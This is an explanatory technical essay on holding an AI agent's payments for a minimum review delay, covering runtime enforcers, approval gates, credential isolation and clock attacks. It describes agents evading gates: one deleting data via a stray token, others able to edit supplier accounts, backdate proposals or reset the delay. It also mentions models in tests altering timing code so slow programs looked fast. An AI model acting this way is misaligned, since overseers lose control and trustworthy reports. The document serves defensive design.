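Their shared storage device, where a write must wait two time units after the last unlock, shows how this works. A program also needs the device's authorisation to write, and it can't write while somebody else holds the lock. The enforcer can delay writes but not authorisations or lock events. One run goes as follows:

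| Time | Event | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the device authorises writing | passes the event on |
| 2 | someone takes the lock | passes the event on |
| 4 | the program requests a write | stores the write |
| 5 | the lock opens | schedules the write for 7 |
| 6 | someone takes the lock again | cancels the schedule and keeps the write |
| 7 | the program requests a second write | stores it too |
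| 8 | the lock opens | schedules both writes for 10 |
| 10 | none | releases both writes |

At time 6 the first write was one time unit from release. The enforcer couldn't refuse the lock, but it could still hold back the write.

A human freeze on a payment works like the lock, and a commit works like a write. In the earlier example, a reviewer freezes a payment at 11:30 and unfreezes it at 12:15. The enforcer first schedules the commit for 14:00, cancels it at the freeze, and reschedules it for 16:15 when the payment is unfrozen. The reviewer can act at any time without the enforcer's permission, and the minimum delay still holds.

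However, the company can't copy the storage rule unchanged. The device's clock starts at the last unlock, so a write long afterwards goes through immediately, but a payment must also wait after its own proposal. One authorisation covers every later write, so under the same rule a single approval would release all payments. The enforcer also keeps writes in order, so a frozen payment would hold up every payment behind it. A vetoed payment would hold them up forever, because this enforcer can delay an event indefinitely but can't delete it. Giving each payment its own enforcer and clock solves all these problems.

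Delaying doesn't help if the enforcer must immediately let through the event that breaks the rule. Renard and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids two events, a and b, before time 2. If the enforcer can delay both, it holds them until then. If it can't delay a, and a occurs at time 1, the rule is broken and the enforcer can't repair it later.

Holding an event can also affect the agent. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes a warning by Jay Ligatti and colleagues, who had studied monitors that hold back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened. They warn that this doesn't work when the program needs a reply to an e-mail, because no reply will come until the e-mail is sent. Similarly, an agent that needs the bank's receipt for its next step has to wait or do something else while the enforcer holds the payment.

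### Enforcers that cause events

The delivery rule was unenforceable because the enforcer could only block events. If it could also make the delivery itself, it could do so just before the decisive tick. Khoury and Hallé therefore ask, for each event, whether a monitor can block it and whether the monitor can add it. The payment gate can block or add a commit, but not a tick. Khoury and Hallé class user input as something a monitor can block but not add, so the gate can ignore an approval, for instance from someone without the authority to give it, but can't produce one.

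Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement* (2024), built an enforcer, WhyEnf, that causes events as well as blocking them. They tested it on rules from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In their setting the enforcer can block the use of personal data and cause its deletion, but it can only observe a user's consent or request for deletion. It enforces two different rules by two different means:

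- To prevent the use of data without consent or another legal ground, it blocks the use.
- To ensure deletion within 30 days of a request, it waits for the system to delete the data and, if that hasn't happened, causes the deletion just before the tick that would break the deadline.

Waiting until the last moment keeps interference low, but it requires the enforcer to be fast enough. Hublet and colleagues state the condition as

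t > δ_S + 2δ_SE + δ_E,

where t is the time between two ticks, δ_S is the longest the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, δ_SE is the longest a message takes between the two, and δ_E is the longest the enforcer needs to respond. With one tick a minute, a payment system should meet this condition easily.

The company can use the same method to end a payment's wait. Suppose it adds the rule that every payment must be committed or cancelled within 24 hours of its proposal. In the notation of Hublet and colleagues, with time in hours, the rule is

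□ (propose(p) → ◇[0,24] (commit(p) ∨ cancel(p))),

where □ means "always" and ◇[0,24] means "at some time in the next 24 hours". An enforcer that can only block events can't guarantee this, because a tick completes the violation. An enforcer that can cancel payments can.

This deadline is compatible with the four-hour delay, but sometimes only a cancellation satisfies both. If a reviewer unfreezes the payment at 09:30 the next morning, it can't leave before 13:30, but its 24 hours end at 10:00. The enforcer must cancel it, even though the reviewer may have just decided that the invoice was genuine. The company could avoid this by restarting the 24 hours whenever a reviewer unfreezes a payment, but then a reviewer could keep a payment pending indefinitely.

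The company also has to choose carefully which events the enforcer may cause. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) show how an enforcer can derive the necessary actions from a policy, so nobody has to specify them by hand. But either a commit or a cancellation satisfies the 24-hour rule. If the enforcer is allowed to cause both, and no other rule requires approval, it could meet the deadline by sending $50,000 to a payee nobody has checked.

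The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) can block, delay or add an event at any instant. According to the paper, earlier enforcers for continuous time could generally only store and delay events, while enforcers that could edit events did so only at fixed ticks. The paper uses hybrid automata, which extend timed automata with quantities that change according to differential equations, such as speed and distance.

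In one example, the enforcer has to keep a car more than 10 metres behind the one in front while a faulty controller issues commands. The controller issues a command to accelerate at 1 second, and the enforcer delays it until 1.29 seconds. The enforcer adds a command to hold the speed at 5.22 seconds, blocks another command to accelerate at 9 seconds, and adds a command to slow down at about 10.67 seconds. The gap stays above 10 metres throughout, whereas it eventually falls below that limit without the enforcer.

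That guarantee depends on predicting how the cars will move, and the example assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed. A timed automaton is enough for the four-hour rule on payments, because the rule depends only on the time since the proposal or the last unfreezing and requires no prediction of what the agent or the reviewer will do.

Neither kind of automaton lets the enforcer cause a human judgment. The enforcer can send the reviewer a reminder, alert a second reviewer or cancel the payment. It could also write "approved" in the log at 13:59. Every payment would then have a recorded approval within four hours, but the record would no longer be evidence that a person had made a decision. Similarly, in the GDPR example, the rule against using data without consent would protect nobody if the enforcer could generate the consent.

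Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor may also be unable to add an action because it lacks a secret key the action requires. The company can arrange this on purpose by accepting an approval only if it is signed with a key that the reviewer alone holds. Neither the enforcer nor the agent can then forge an approval.

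## The gate: where the delay must be enforced

An enforcer can guarantee the four-hour wait only if the gate, which holds the payment in the meantime, leaves it no other route to the bank. Agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, already include a way to pause a run until a person approves an action. Tests of six frameworks suggest that a company should put its gate outside the framework rather than build it from this feature.

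### What a pause should guarantee

In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, Sajjad Khan lists four guarantees that people reasonably expect when they pause or stop an agent:

- While the run waits for a decision, none of its gated actions takes effect.
- A rejected action never takes effect.
- Each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats part of the run.
- Once the framework has reported that a run has stopped or timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

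Khan tested six widely used open-source frameworks, and none provided all four. Five can ask for approval before an action, but in each of them a consequential action could take effect during the pause, so a rejection came too late to prevent it. The sixth asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, and let actions take effect even after someone had cancelled the run.

A longer pause, even one of four hours, would not help. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds in two of the frameworks, and the action took effect every time, before anyone could have answered.

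In 1,200 runs with four language models, an action took effect during the pause 215 times. Khan chose tasks that tend to trigger this failure, so the count doesn't estimate how often it happens in practice. On customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly worked in a way that avoided the failure, but nothing in the frameworks required them to.

### One payment, from proposal to release

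Khan's fix is SoundGate, a separate program that every consequential action must pass through. SoundGate runs outside the framework, so a fault in the framework's scheduling can't let through a payment that the gate has not released. A gate of this kind, with a four-hour delay added, would handle the $50,000 payment as follows.

At 10:00 the agent's model produces a tool call with a payee, an account number and an amount. Before the payment tool can contact the bank, a short piece of code around it, the wrapper, intercepts the call and submits the payment to the gate. SoundGate's wrapper is 22 lines of Python, and Khan used it without changing any framework's own code. If the wrapper can't reach the gate, it refuses the payment.

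The gate records the payment under an identity made up of the run it belongs to and a key that stays the same if the framework submits the same payment again. To enforce the delay, the gate must also record when the agent proposed the payment. It then responds that the payment is on hold. The rest of the run can continue, so the agent can keep reading invoices during the delay.

SoundGate writes releases and cancellations to disk before it confirms them, but it deliberately doesn't store holds. If it crashed at 13:00, the agent would have to resubmit the payment and the four-hour window would restart. This is safe because the payment would leave late rather than early. With a window this long, though, a company would probably also want to store the hold and its start time.

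The reviewer's decision reaches the gate with a code computed from a secret, which prevents the agent from forging an approval. The gate also holds this secret, so the code doesn't protect against a gate that someone has tampered with. A signature made with the reviewer's own key would protect against both.

Before releasing the payment, the gate checks that nobody has cancelled the run, that the payment has not already been released, and that the reviewer has approved it and not vetoed it. To enforce the delay, the gate also checks that at least four hours have passed since the proposal or the last unfreezing. It then marks the payment as released and refuses any further attempt to send it under the same identity.

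This ensures that the payment is sent at most once, but it doesn't guarantee that the payment is sent at all. If the wrapper crashes after the release but before contacting the bank, no money moves, and the gate refuses a second submission as a duplicate. Someone then has to check with the bank and propose the payment again under a new key.

The choice of key matters for the same reason. If the software generates a new key for every attempt, the gate can't detect a repeat. If the key is only the supplier and the amount, the gate will reject a second genuine invoice for the same sum in the same run. Using the invoice number as the key avoids both problems.

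Some payments also have more than one step. A card payment, for instance, may be authorised first and captured later. Khan advises gating the step that nobody can reverse, which for a card payment is usually the capture. The gate treats each step as a separate action, so rejecting the capture does not undo the authorisation.

### What SoundGate achieved, and how to add a delay

With SoundGate in place, none of the same 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. SoundGate also blocked every other failure that Khan had measured in the six frameworks. To check that the gate didn't simply refuse everything, Khan ran 20 customer-service tasks in which it received immediate approval for every change to the data. All 20 changes went through, with the gate adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

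Khan also verified the part of SoundGate that decides whether to release an action. The proofs cover a mathematical model of it with any number of runs and actions. A model checker also checked all 74.8 million states of a smaller version, in which requests could arrive in any order. To test whether the actual program matches the model, Khan ran both on 12 million random operations and found no differences. This is strong evidence of a match, but not proof. In the process, Khan found two bugs that earlier tests had missed, one of which could have released the same action twice.

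SoundGate has no minimum delay, so an approval at 10:02 would release the payment at 10:02. Its guarantees hold for a pause of any length. A company could add the delay without altering the verified part by putting a small program between the reviewers and the gate. The program would pass on vetoes at once but keep each approval until 14:00. Khan's proofs would still apply because they allow decisions to arrive at any moment. Khan uses the same argument for an add-on that rejects actions after they have waited too long.

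The delay would then depend on the new program, which would need to be verified separately, for example with the payment automaton. The new program would also have to be the only one with the secret for sending decisions to the gate. If a reviewer's browser also had the secret, the reviewer could still release the payment at 10:02.

### Complete mediation and the bank's credentials

These results all assume complete mediation, meaning that every route to a consequential effect passes through the gate. The proofs cover only the gate's decisions, so they don't apply to a payment that bypasses it.

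Other monitors for agents depend on the same assumption. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) guarantee that their monitor, FORGE, blocks every action its policy denies, provided that it intercepts every relevant action and receives accurate facts about earlier events. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but not network connections that the agent's code opens in other ways. *VIGIL* has a similar limit, because its record of a run contains tool calls but not what happens inside a script that the agent starts.

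The PocketOS agent bypassed the expected route without any attacker's help, using a stray token to send a command directly to Railway. A gate around an official "delete volume" tool would not have delayed the command, because it never went through that tool.

The most direct remedy is to give the bank's credentials to the gate and keep them out of every file, setting and log the agent can read. If the agent then tries to bypass the gate, the bank will refuse its request because it lacks valid credentials. FORGE can work this way for web requests, since its monitor can add a credential on the server after allowing a request.

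In SoundGate's basic design, the gate only approves the payment, and the tool then contacts the bank to send it. The tool therefore needs the credentials, and a faulty tool could use them without the gate's approval. If only the gate has the credentials, it must send the payment itself.

Network restrictions add a second layer. Khan tested two Linux mechanisms that let an agent's tools connect only to the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, the tool produces an error the first time it tries to reach the outside world. Without the restriction, it would bypass the gate, which might go unnoticed. These two mechanisms do not cover effects that travel through shared files or other programs on the same machine, so Khan added a third. It blocked all three local channels tested, which an unwrapped tool could otherwise use to bypass the gate.

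Even then, indirect routes remain. An agent that can edit the supplier list could change a known supplier's account number and wait for an ordinary payment to go there. When the company decides which actions must wait, it has to include that edit. It must also keep the agent away from the gate's own settings, or the agent could set D to zero. Palumbo and colleagues exclude such cases from their guarantee.

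### Can a rule mention elapsed time?

The gate also needs a rule to apply. Several research groups have built policy engines that check an agent's tool calls against written rules before the calls run. Their papers often call these rules "temporal", usually meaning that the rules constrain the order of events. Such a rule can require an approval before a payment, but it doesn't distinguish an approval given four hours earlier from one given two seconds earlier.

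*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, an engine whose rules use predicates such as Before and After. Agent-C checks a call while the model is producing it and makes the model try again if the call would break a rule. On customer-service tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance with the rules from 77.4% to 100%. The patterns in *VIGIL* include precedence, where one event must come before another, and response, where one must follow another. None of these relations measures how much time has passed.

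*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentSpec, an earlier engine, as mainly checking the current call, with some rules that also take earlier events into account. The description mentions no rule about elapsed time.

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes a new policy for each task from the user's request. The policy lists the permitted sequences of calls and can restrict their arguments, for instance by allowing refunds only to people in the transaction history. Tiffany and colleagues note that a policy determines which calls the agent may make, "but not when they occur". A developer could probably work around this, because the conditions on arguments are Python functions, which can read a clock. Sapien leaves human confirmation to a separate policy that runs after it.

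Palumbo and colleagues are the most explicit about the gap. FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts, and they write that it has "no first-class notion of time". They suggest adding time operators so that authors could state rate limits and time-bounded obligations without "manual bookkeeping over timestamps". With that bookkeeping, an author could already write the four-hour rule in roughly this form:

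`Deny(a) :- Payment(a), ProposedAt(a, t), Now(n), n < t + 240.`

The rule denies payment a if the agent proposed it at minute t and fewer than 240 minutes have passed since then. Other software must supply the current time and the proposal time, and must update the proposal time when a reviewer unfreezes the payment.

A greater difficulty is that FORGE and Sapien return a denial to the agent, which can then try something else. For a delayed payment, the agent would have to ask again at 14:00, and the engine would have to recognise the new call as the same payment. Otherwise, the four hours would restart with every attempt. Besides allowing or denying a payment, a gate therefore needs to be able to hold it and release it later without the agent's help.

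### A language that measures time, and the lack of data to test it

Kekatos and colleagues used a language that can measure time. In their study, from November 2026, they wrote rules in metric first-order temporal logic, whose operators can carry time limits, and checked them with an existing monitor called MonPoly. Three of their rules depended on elapsed time:

- An agent may export data only if someone consented less than 24 hours earlier.
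- An agent may operate a device at most twice in six hours.
- An agent may execute a command only if someone authorised it less than eight hours earlier.

MonPoly gave different verdicts on the same action when only the timing changed. Two of these rules set a maximum age for a permission, and the other is a cap. None of them is a minimum delay, but the language can express one. With time in minutes, this formula describes a violation of the four-hour rule:

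`commit(p) AND ONCE[0,240) (propose(p) OR unfreeze(p))`

The formula matches any payment that commits less than 240 minutes after its proposal or an unfreezing. A gate could run this check just before release and hold the payment if the formula matched.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the timed rules only on short logs they wrote themselves, because the public benchmarks they examined contain no timestamps. For their other rules, they replayed recorded runs without running an agent. The recordings came from AgentDojo, where planted instructions are meant to hijack an agent, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from steps that each look harmless. They also used R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe records.

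Five general rules required an approval before a type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The results were:

| Recorded runs | Share that the rules flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 23.6% |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |
| Safe R-Judge records | 16.3% |

The AgentDojo figures are of little use for judging approval rules, because none of the runs contains an approval, so a rule that requires one before a payment flags every payment. On the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for choosing what a person should look at, but not for blocking actions. If a gate delayed payments instead of blocking them, a false alarm would make a supplier wait four hours rather than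 lose the whole payment, but that would still be a serious problem if it affected four harmless runs in five.

On the banking tasks, the payment rule alone flagged 44% of harmless runs. Limiting it to payees who did not appear in earlier account data cut this to 24%, but also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%.

However, an attacker could plant text that made an unknown payee look familiar, which defeated the check in 94% of the banking runs it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then accepted a payee only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the tested attacks got past this version, and it detected as many attacks as before. A gate should be equally strict about its own inputs. If it read the proposal time from text the agent can write, the agent could backdate a payment proposal to get around the delay.

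Approvals are nearly absent from the other attack benchmarks too, with 6 in STAC's 483 attacks and 2 in R-Judge's 571 records. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything after that. Kekatos and colleagues found that approvals are more common in τ-bench, which consists of simulated conversations with customers. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the user gave permission before the agent changed any data. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to test whether approvals stop them.

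None of the three attack benchmarks includes timestamps, so researchers can't use them to measure how well a minimum delay works. Kekatos and colleagues propose that future benchmarks record twelve facts about each event, including its time and an identifier for any approval.

### Binding the decision to one exact payment

Suppose the reviewer approves the payment at 11:00. The payment can't leave for another three hours, and the approval must not apply to anything else in that time. In SoundGate, the code that protects a decision covers the run, the key and the verdict, but it covers the account number and amount only if the key includes them. If the key is just "invoice 4417", the approval also applies to a payment of a different amount to a different account under the same key.

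The gate can prevent this with a hash, a short code computed from all the payment's details that changes if any of them changes. The reviewer's decision then applies only to that hash. If the agent corrects the amount at 12:00, the corrected payment has a new hash, so it counts as a new proposal and needs its own approval and four-hour delay.

The gate needs the invoice number to recognise duplicates, as well as the hash to tie the approval to the details. With only a hash, two payments for the same invoice that differ by one cent would look like separate payments, and the gate might release both.

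The reviewer also has to see the details that the hash covers. If the agent writes the summary on the reviewer's screen, the reviewer may approve "March invoice, cleaning services" while the gate sends the money to an account number the reviewer never saw. It is safer for the gate to build the screen from its stored copy of the payment and send that same copy at 14:00, so that the agent can't supply the details a second time.

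Kekatos and colleagues likewise propose that an approval should apply to an exact payee and amount, not to payments in general. They could not test this because the benchmarks lack the necessary information.

Palumbo and colleagues did test narrower approvals, though not for payments. In one experiment, several agents looked up drug labels in a government database, and each approval covered only one session of one agent. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct, although the average trial took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. They also used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit, so any edit after a scan required a new one. A change to a payment should likewise require a new approval.

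### Checking again at 14:00

The facts that justified the payment may change even if the payment itself does not. A colleague may pay the invoice by hand at noon, or the supplier may call to report that someone has broken into its e-mail account. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. A delay makes the problem worse because it stretches the time between the check and the action from seconds to hours. Khan leaves this problem outside SoundGate's scope.

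The gate should therefore check the important facts again immediately before it releases the payment. For the $50,000 invoice, these might be that

- nobody has paid the invoice in the meantime;
- the supplier's account number in the company's records is still the one the reviewer saw;
- nobody has put a fraud warning on the supplier;
- the company's account still holds enough money.

The first check also covers a gap in SoundGate's protection against duplicates, which works only within a single run. If the agent starts a new run the next morning and proposes the same invoice again, SoundGate treats it as a new payment.

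An enforcer can guarantee these checks because it only has to block a commit when one of them fails. The checks can't shorten the minimum delay, since they can hold a payment back but never release it early. The gate must get the facts from a source the agent can't edit. Otherwise, an agent that had changed the supplier's account number could also change the record used for the check.

A short gap remains between the last check and the payment. Suppose two payments of $50,000 come due at 14:00 and the account holds $80,000. If the gate checks the balance for both before it sends either, both pass. The gate has to check and send one payment at a time, and subtract from the balance any money it has sent that the bank has not yet deducted.

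## The clock the guard reads, and how it can be wrong

The gate can hold the $50,000 payment until 14:00 only if it can tell when four hours have passed. In the timed automaton, the clock x is exact and only a reset can change it. A real gate has no such clock, so it computes x by subtraction. It stores a clock reading when the agent proposes the payment, takes another when it checks the guard, and releases the payment only if

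now − start ≥ D.

An error in any of these three values can send the payment early.

### What a computer's clocks measure

Nasrullah and Anwar (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on digital clocks, describe how a computer keeps time. A quartz crystal produces a regular signal, and a hardware counter counts its cycles from the moment the machine powers on. The operating system converts the count into seconds and offers programs several clocks based on it. Arch Linux's *clock_getres(2)*, a page of the Linux manual, lists how they differ:

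| Clock | After a restart | While the machine is suspended | If an administrator sets the time | If a time service corrects the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | continues | continues | jumps | changes speed |
| Monotonic clock | starts from zero | stops | no effect | changes speed |
| Boot-time clock | starts from zero | continues | no effect | changes speed |
| Raw monotonic clock | starts from zero | stops | no effect | no effect |

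The wall clock gives the date and time of day. The monotonic and boot-time clocks only measure time since the machine started, but they never run backwards. The boot-time clock includes time the machine spends suspended, and the monotonic clock leaves it out. In the manual's sample output, the machine had been suspended for several hours, so the boot-time clock reads 20 hours 11 minutes and the monotonic clock 14 hours 33 minutes.

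The boot-time clock suits a four-hour wait best, since nobody can set it and it counts suspended time, but it returns to zero when the gate restarts. If the gate restarts at noon, it calculates the wait by subtracting a reading taken before the restart from one taken after it. If the program allows negative numbers, the result is always less than the real wait, so the payment leaves late. If it doesn't, a negative result can wrap round to a very large positive one, and the guard opens at once.

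Moving the gate to a standby server is more dangerous. Suppose the first server had been running for an hour when the agent proposed the payment, and the standby has been running for a month. Subtracting the first server's reading from the standby's gives about a month, so the gate releases the payment immediately. The gate should therefore store which machine and which start-up each reading came from. If two readings differ in either, the gate can restart the four-hour wait.

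A virtual machine's clock can also go wrong when a cloud provider moves the machine to different hardware while it runs. QEMU's developers, who make software for running virtual machines, describe a move from a host whose counter runs 50 parts per million slow to one whose counter runs 50 parts per million fast. The counter's value also jumps, by an amount that depends on how well the two hosts agree on the time. UAPI Group's *UAPI.13 VMClock* addresses this by having the host give the virtual machine a formula for converting its counter into real time and a signal to discard any corrections it worked out before the move.

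A gate with a correct clock can still release a vetoed payment if it is restored from a snapshot taken before the veto. Suppose a payment becomes pending at 10:00, an administrator saves a snapshot of the gate at 11:00, a reviewer vetoes the payment at 11:30, and the administrator restores the snapshot at 15:00. The restored gate lists the payment as pending and has no record of the veto. Its clock correctly shows that five hours have passed, so a veto window would release the payment. After a restore, the gate needs to fetch any decisions made since the snapshot from a separate record, or restart every window and ask the reviewers again.

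### How long the payment really waits

Suppose the clock runs fast by at most a fraction ρ, and its forward jumps during the wait add up to at most ε seconds. After T seconds of real time, it has advanced by at most (1 + ρ)T + ε. The guard x ≥ D can't open before this reaches D, so the real wait is at least

(D − ε) / (1 + ρ).

To guarantee a real wait of D, the company should set the guard to

D(1 + ρ) + ε.

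The company could set ρ to 200 parts per million, or 200 microseconds per second. According to lecture slides from Princeton University (2019), Google's Spanner database assumes this as its worst-case drift, and in a year of data, faulty processors were six times more common than faulty clocks. For ε, five seconds is a generous allowance for corrections from a working time service.

With D = 14,400 seconds, a guard set to exactly D guarantees a delay of only about 14,392 seconds. Drift accounts for 2.9 seconds of the shortfall and jumps for the other five. Setting the guard to 14,407.9 seconds, or about 14,408, corrects for both. The extra eight seconds make no difference to a supplier or a reviewer, so ordinary clock error is easy to fix.

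If the clock jumps forward by an hour, a four-hour guard leaves only three hours for review. This can happen without an attacker. For example, a gate that stores local times might receive a payment at 00:30 on the night daylight saving time begins and schedule it for 04:30. The clock skips from 02:00 to 03:00 that night, so the payment leaves after three hours. Storing times in UTC, which has no daylight saving, prevents this. A margin could also cover the jump, but the guard would have to be five hours for every payment.

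The allowance ε must also cover the total of all the jumps. If a time service corrected the clock once a minute and could move it forward five seconds each time, the 240 corrections in four hours could shorten the wait by 20 minutes. A better rule limits how far the clock may be from the true time. If both readings are within two seconds of the true time, their difference is wrong by at most four seconds, however many corrections came in between.

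### Fast clocks and slow clocks

Only a clock that runs fast or jumps forward breaks a minimum delay. If the clock runs slow or stops, the payment leaves late or not at all, but the rule still holds. For example, a developer might mistakenly choose the Linux clock that counts only the processor time a program has used. The payment would then wait for weeks, because a waiting gate uses hardly any processor time.

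A deadline fails in the opposite direction, when the clock runs slow. A slow clock would let a payment stay pending past the 24-hour limit, so the gate has to act early by some margin. With the same drift and five seconds of backward jumps, the gate should cancel the payment after 86,377 seconds instead of 86,400. A slow clock would also keep old consent valid for too long under the time limit that Kekatos and colleagues tested. A company therefore can't make all its timing rules safe by choosing a clock that tends to run slow.

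A stopped clock can also undermine the minimum delay indirectly, because it leaves every payment stuck and an administrator may set the time forward by hand to clear the queue. That would release payments the agent had proposed a minute earlier. An alarm that compares the gate's clock with another would reveal the fault before the queue grew.

### Why errors do not build up from one payment to the next

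Tiny clock errors accumulate in some timed automata, which matters because a gate may handle thousands of payments. Anuj Puri showed that an automaton that is safe with perfect clocks can become unsafe if its clocks drift by any amount, however small.

Kordy, Langerak and Polderman (2010), in *Re-verification of a Lip Synchronization Protocol using Robust Reachability*, illustrate this with two clocks, x and y, and a loop. The loop starts with x = 1 and y = 0. A possible run goes as follows:

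1. Time passes until x reaches 2, and the automaton resets x. With perfect clocks, y now reads 1.
2. Time passes until y reaches 2, and the automaton resets y. With perfect clocks, x now reads 1 again.

Now let y gain 0.001 in the first step. It reads 1.001 when the second step begins, so it reaches 2 early, when x is only 0.999. The next round starts from there, and x can lose another 0.001. After 1,000 rounds x has fallen to 0, and an error location that is unreachable with perfect clocks becomes reachable. A smaller drift has the same effect after more rounds.

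De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues developed a general test for this problem in *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*. The test lets each clock drift by a small fraction and widens every guard by a small amount Δ, so that x ≥ 4 becomes x ≥ 4 − Δ. An automaton is robustly safe if, for some positive drift and some positive Δ, it still never reaches a bad state. De Wulf and colleagues proved that an algorithm can always decide whether an automaton is robustly safe. Their algorithm builds all the regions and is too slow for practical use, but Kordy and colleagues used a zone-based algorithm in a prototype built on UPPAAL.

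If the guard is exactly four hours, the payment automaton fails the test, because any widening lets the payment leave early. If the guard is eight seconds longer, at 14,408 seconds, the automaton passes and can tolerate a widening of up to eight seconds. *Timed Automata Robustness Analysis via Model Checking* (2021) describes how to find the largest widening that keeps an automaton safe, which measures how much timing error its design can tolerate.

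The widening can also cover the fact that a program can't check its guards continuously. De Wulf and colleagues consider a program that repeatedly reads a clock, evaluates the guards and takes a step. If each round takes at most Δ_L and the clock updates at least once every Δ_P, then without drift it is enough that the automaton is safe for some widening

Δ > 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P.

If each is one second, this comes to just over seven seconds, which is within the payment's margin. The condition applies to automata in general and is stricter than the payment needs, because a gate that reads its clock late only releases the payment later.

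Errors can't build up in the payment automaton because it has only one clock. In the loop, y keeps running when the automaton resets x, so y carries the error into the next round. The gate starts measuring from zero each time the agent proposes a payment, so earlier payments have no effect. The ten-thousandth payment can therefore leave no sooner after its proposal than the first could. Unfreezing also restarts the measurement from zero, so errors don't build up over repeated freezes either. The company would need the full test if it added rules that passed a time from one payment to the next, such as calculating each release time from the previous one.

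### Who can change the clock

The eight-second margin protects against an inaccurate clock, but not against an attacker who can choose the error. Nasrullah and Anwar divide attacks on clocks into three classes. In "time travel" the clock jumps (for the payment, a large ε), in "time warping" it runs too fast or too slow (a large ρ), and in the third class its readings become less precise (small errors in both directions).

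On an ordinary server, any software with administrator rights can set the wall clock, and it may also be able to change the speed of the other clocks or interfere with the counter they rely on. Bugs often give attackers these rights. Nasrullah and Anwar count 1,198 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel from 2018 to 2023, 549 of them critical. If the server is a virtual machine, the software hosting it can also alter the time the gate receives.

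In tests, AI models have already changed the code that timed their programs so that slow programs appeared fast. An agent with administrator rights on the gate's machine could tamper with the gate's clock in a similar way. The company should therefore run the gate on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to. It needs a separate machine anyway to keep the bank's credentials away from the agent.

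The stored start time needs similar protection, because moving it back by four hours has the same effect as moving the clock forward by four hours. The gate should read the clock itself when a proposal arrives and store the time where only the gate can write. It must take a new reading for each proposal, because if it reused one from 08:00 for a payment proposed at 10:00, the payment could leave at noon.

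### Making changes to D wait

An attacker who can set the delay D to zero doesn't need to tamper with the clock. A change that shortens D should therefore take effect only after the current D has passed, and reviewers should be notified and have a chance to veto it before then. A change that lengthens D can take effect immediately.

Suppose someone requests at 10:00 that D drop from four hours to zero. The change takes effect at 14:00 at the earliest. Payments the agent proposes before then should keep the four-hour wait. Otherwise a payment proposed at 13:59 could go out a minute later.

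A payment proposed at 14:01, however, leaves before reviewers can look at it, even though they had four hours to object to the change in the setting. If they miss that one notice, every later payment can leave without review, so the company has reason to require a longer wait and a second person's approval for changes to the setting. Splitting the reduction into steps doesn't get around the rule, since the first step still has to wait four hours.

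The same treatment must cover anything else that could shorten the wait, such as the choice of clock, the list of time servers and updates to the gate's own code. Urgent repairs would then have to wait too, but the company could let an administrator stop all payments during a repair, because stopping payments can't break a minimum delay.

### Getting the time from other machines

A gate that runs without interruption barely needs an outside time source to measure four hours. If its own counter runs fast by 200 parts per million, it gains less than three seconds over that period. An outside source is useful after a restart or a move to another server, and as a check on the gate's own clock.

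Most computers get the time through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a computer asks a server for the time and adjusts its wall clock. *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol*, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds authentication, so the computer can check which server sent a reply and that nobody altered it on the way.

Authentication can't prevent an attacker from delaying a message. NTP calculates the time as if the request and the reply took equally long to travel, so delaying one of them makes the computer miscalculate the time by up to half the round trip. Computers normally reject a server if the round trip exceeds one second. This limits the error to half a second per reading, or one second for the difference between two readings, which is well within ε.

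An attacker can also remove the protection by making authenticated NTP fail, if the software then falls back to ordinary NTP. Under the IETF standard, software should not fall back this way unless a user explicitly chooses it. Authentication also doesn't show that the server's time is correct. Nasrullah and Anwar cite research in which a handful of malicious servers in the public NTP pool could disrupt computers across entire countries.

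*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026) describes a protocol that addresses dishonest servers more directly. A computer sends a random number to a server, which returns a signed message with the time, a margin of error called the radius, and proof that it signed the message after receiving that number, so an old reply can't be reused. The computer asks at least three servers under different management, one after another, and derives each new number from the previous reply. If a later reply gives an earlier time than a previous reply, even after allowing for both radii, the signed messages prove that at least one server was wrong.

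A gate could use these messages as evidence that a payment had waited. It would request one signed time after the proposal and another before the release. If the servers are honest and the times are M₁ and M₂ with radii R₁ and R₂, the real wait was at least

(M₂ − R₂) − (M₁ + R₁).

With radii of three seconds, the two times must be at least 14,406 seconds apart. Delaying the messages can't shorten the wait, because a delayed first request makes the start later and a delayed second reply makes the release later. This holds only if the gate uses the signed times without NTP's correction for travel time.

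In March 2026 Ladd and Dansarie's Roughtime draft was waiting for publication as an experimental specification. It leaves open who maintains the list of trusted servers and who decides what happens to a server that gave the wrong time.

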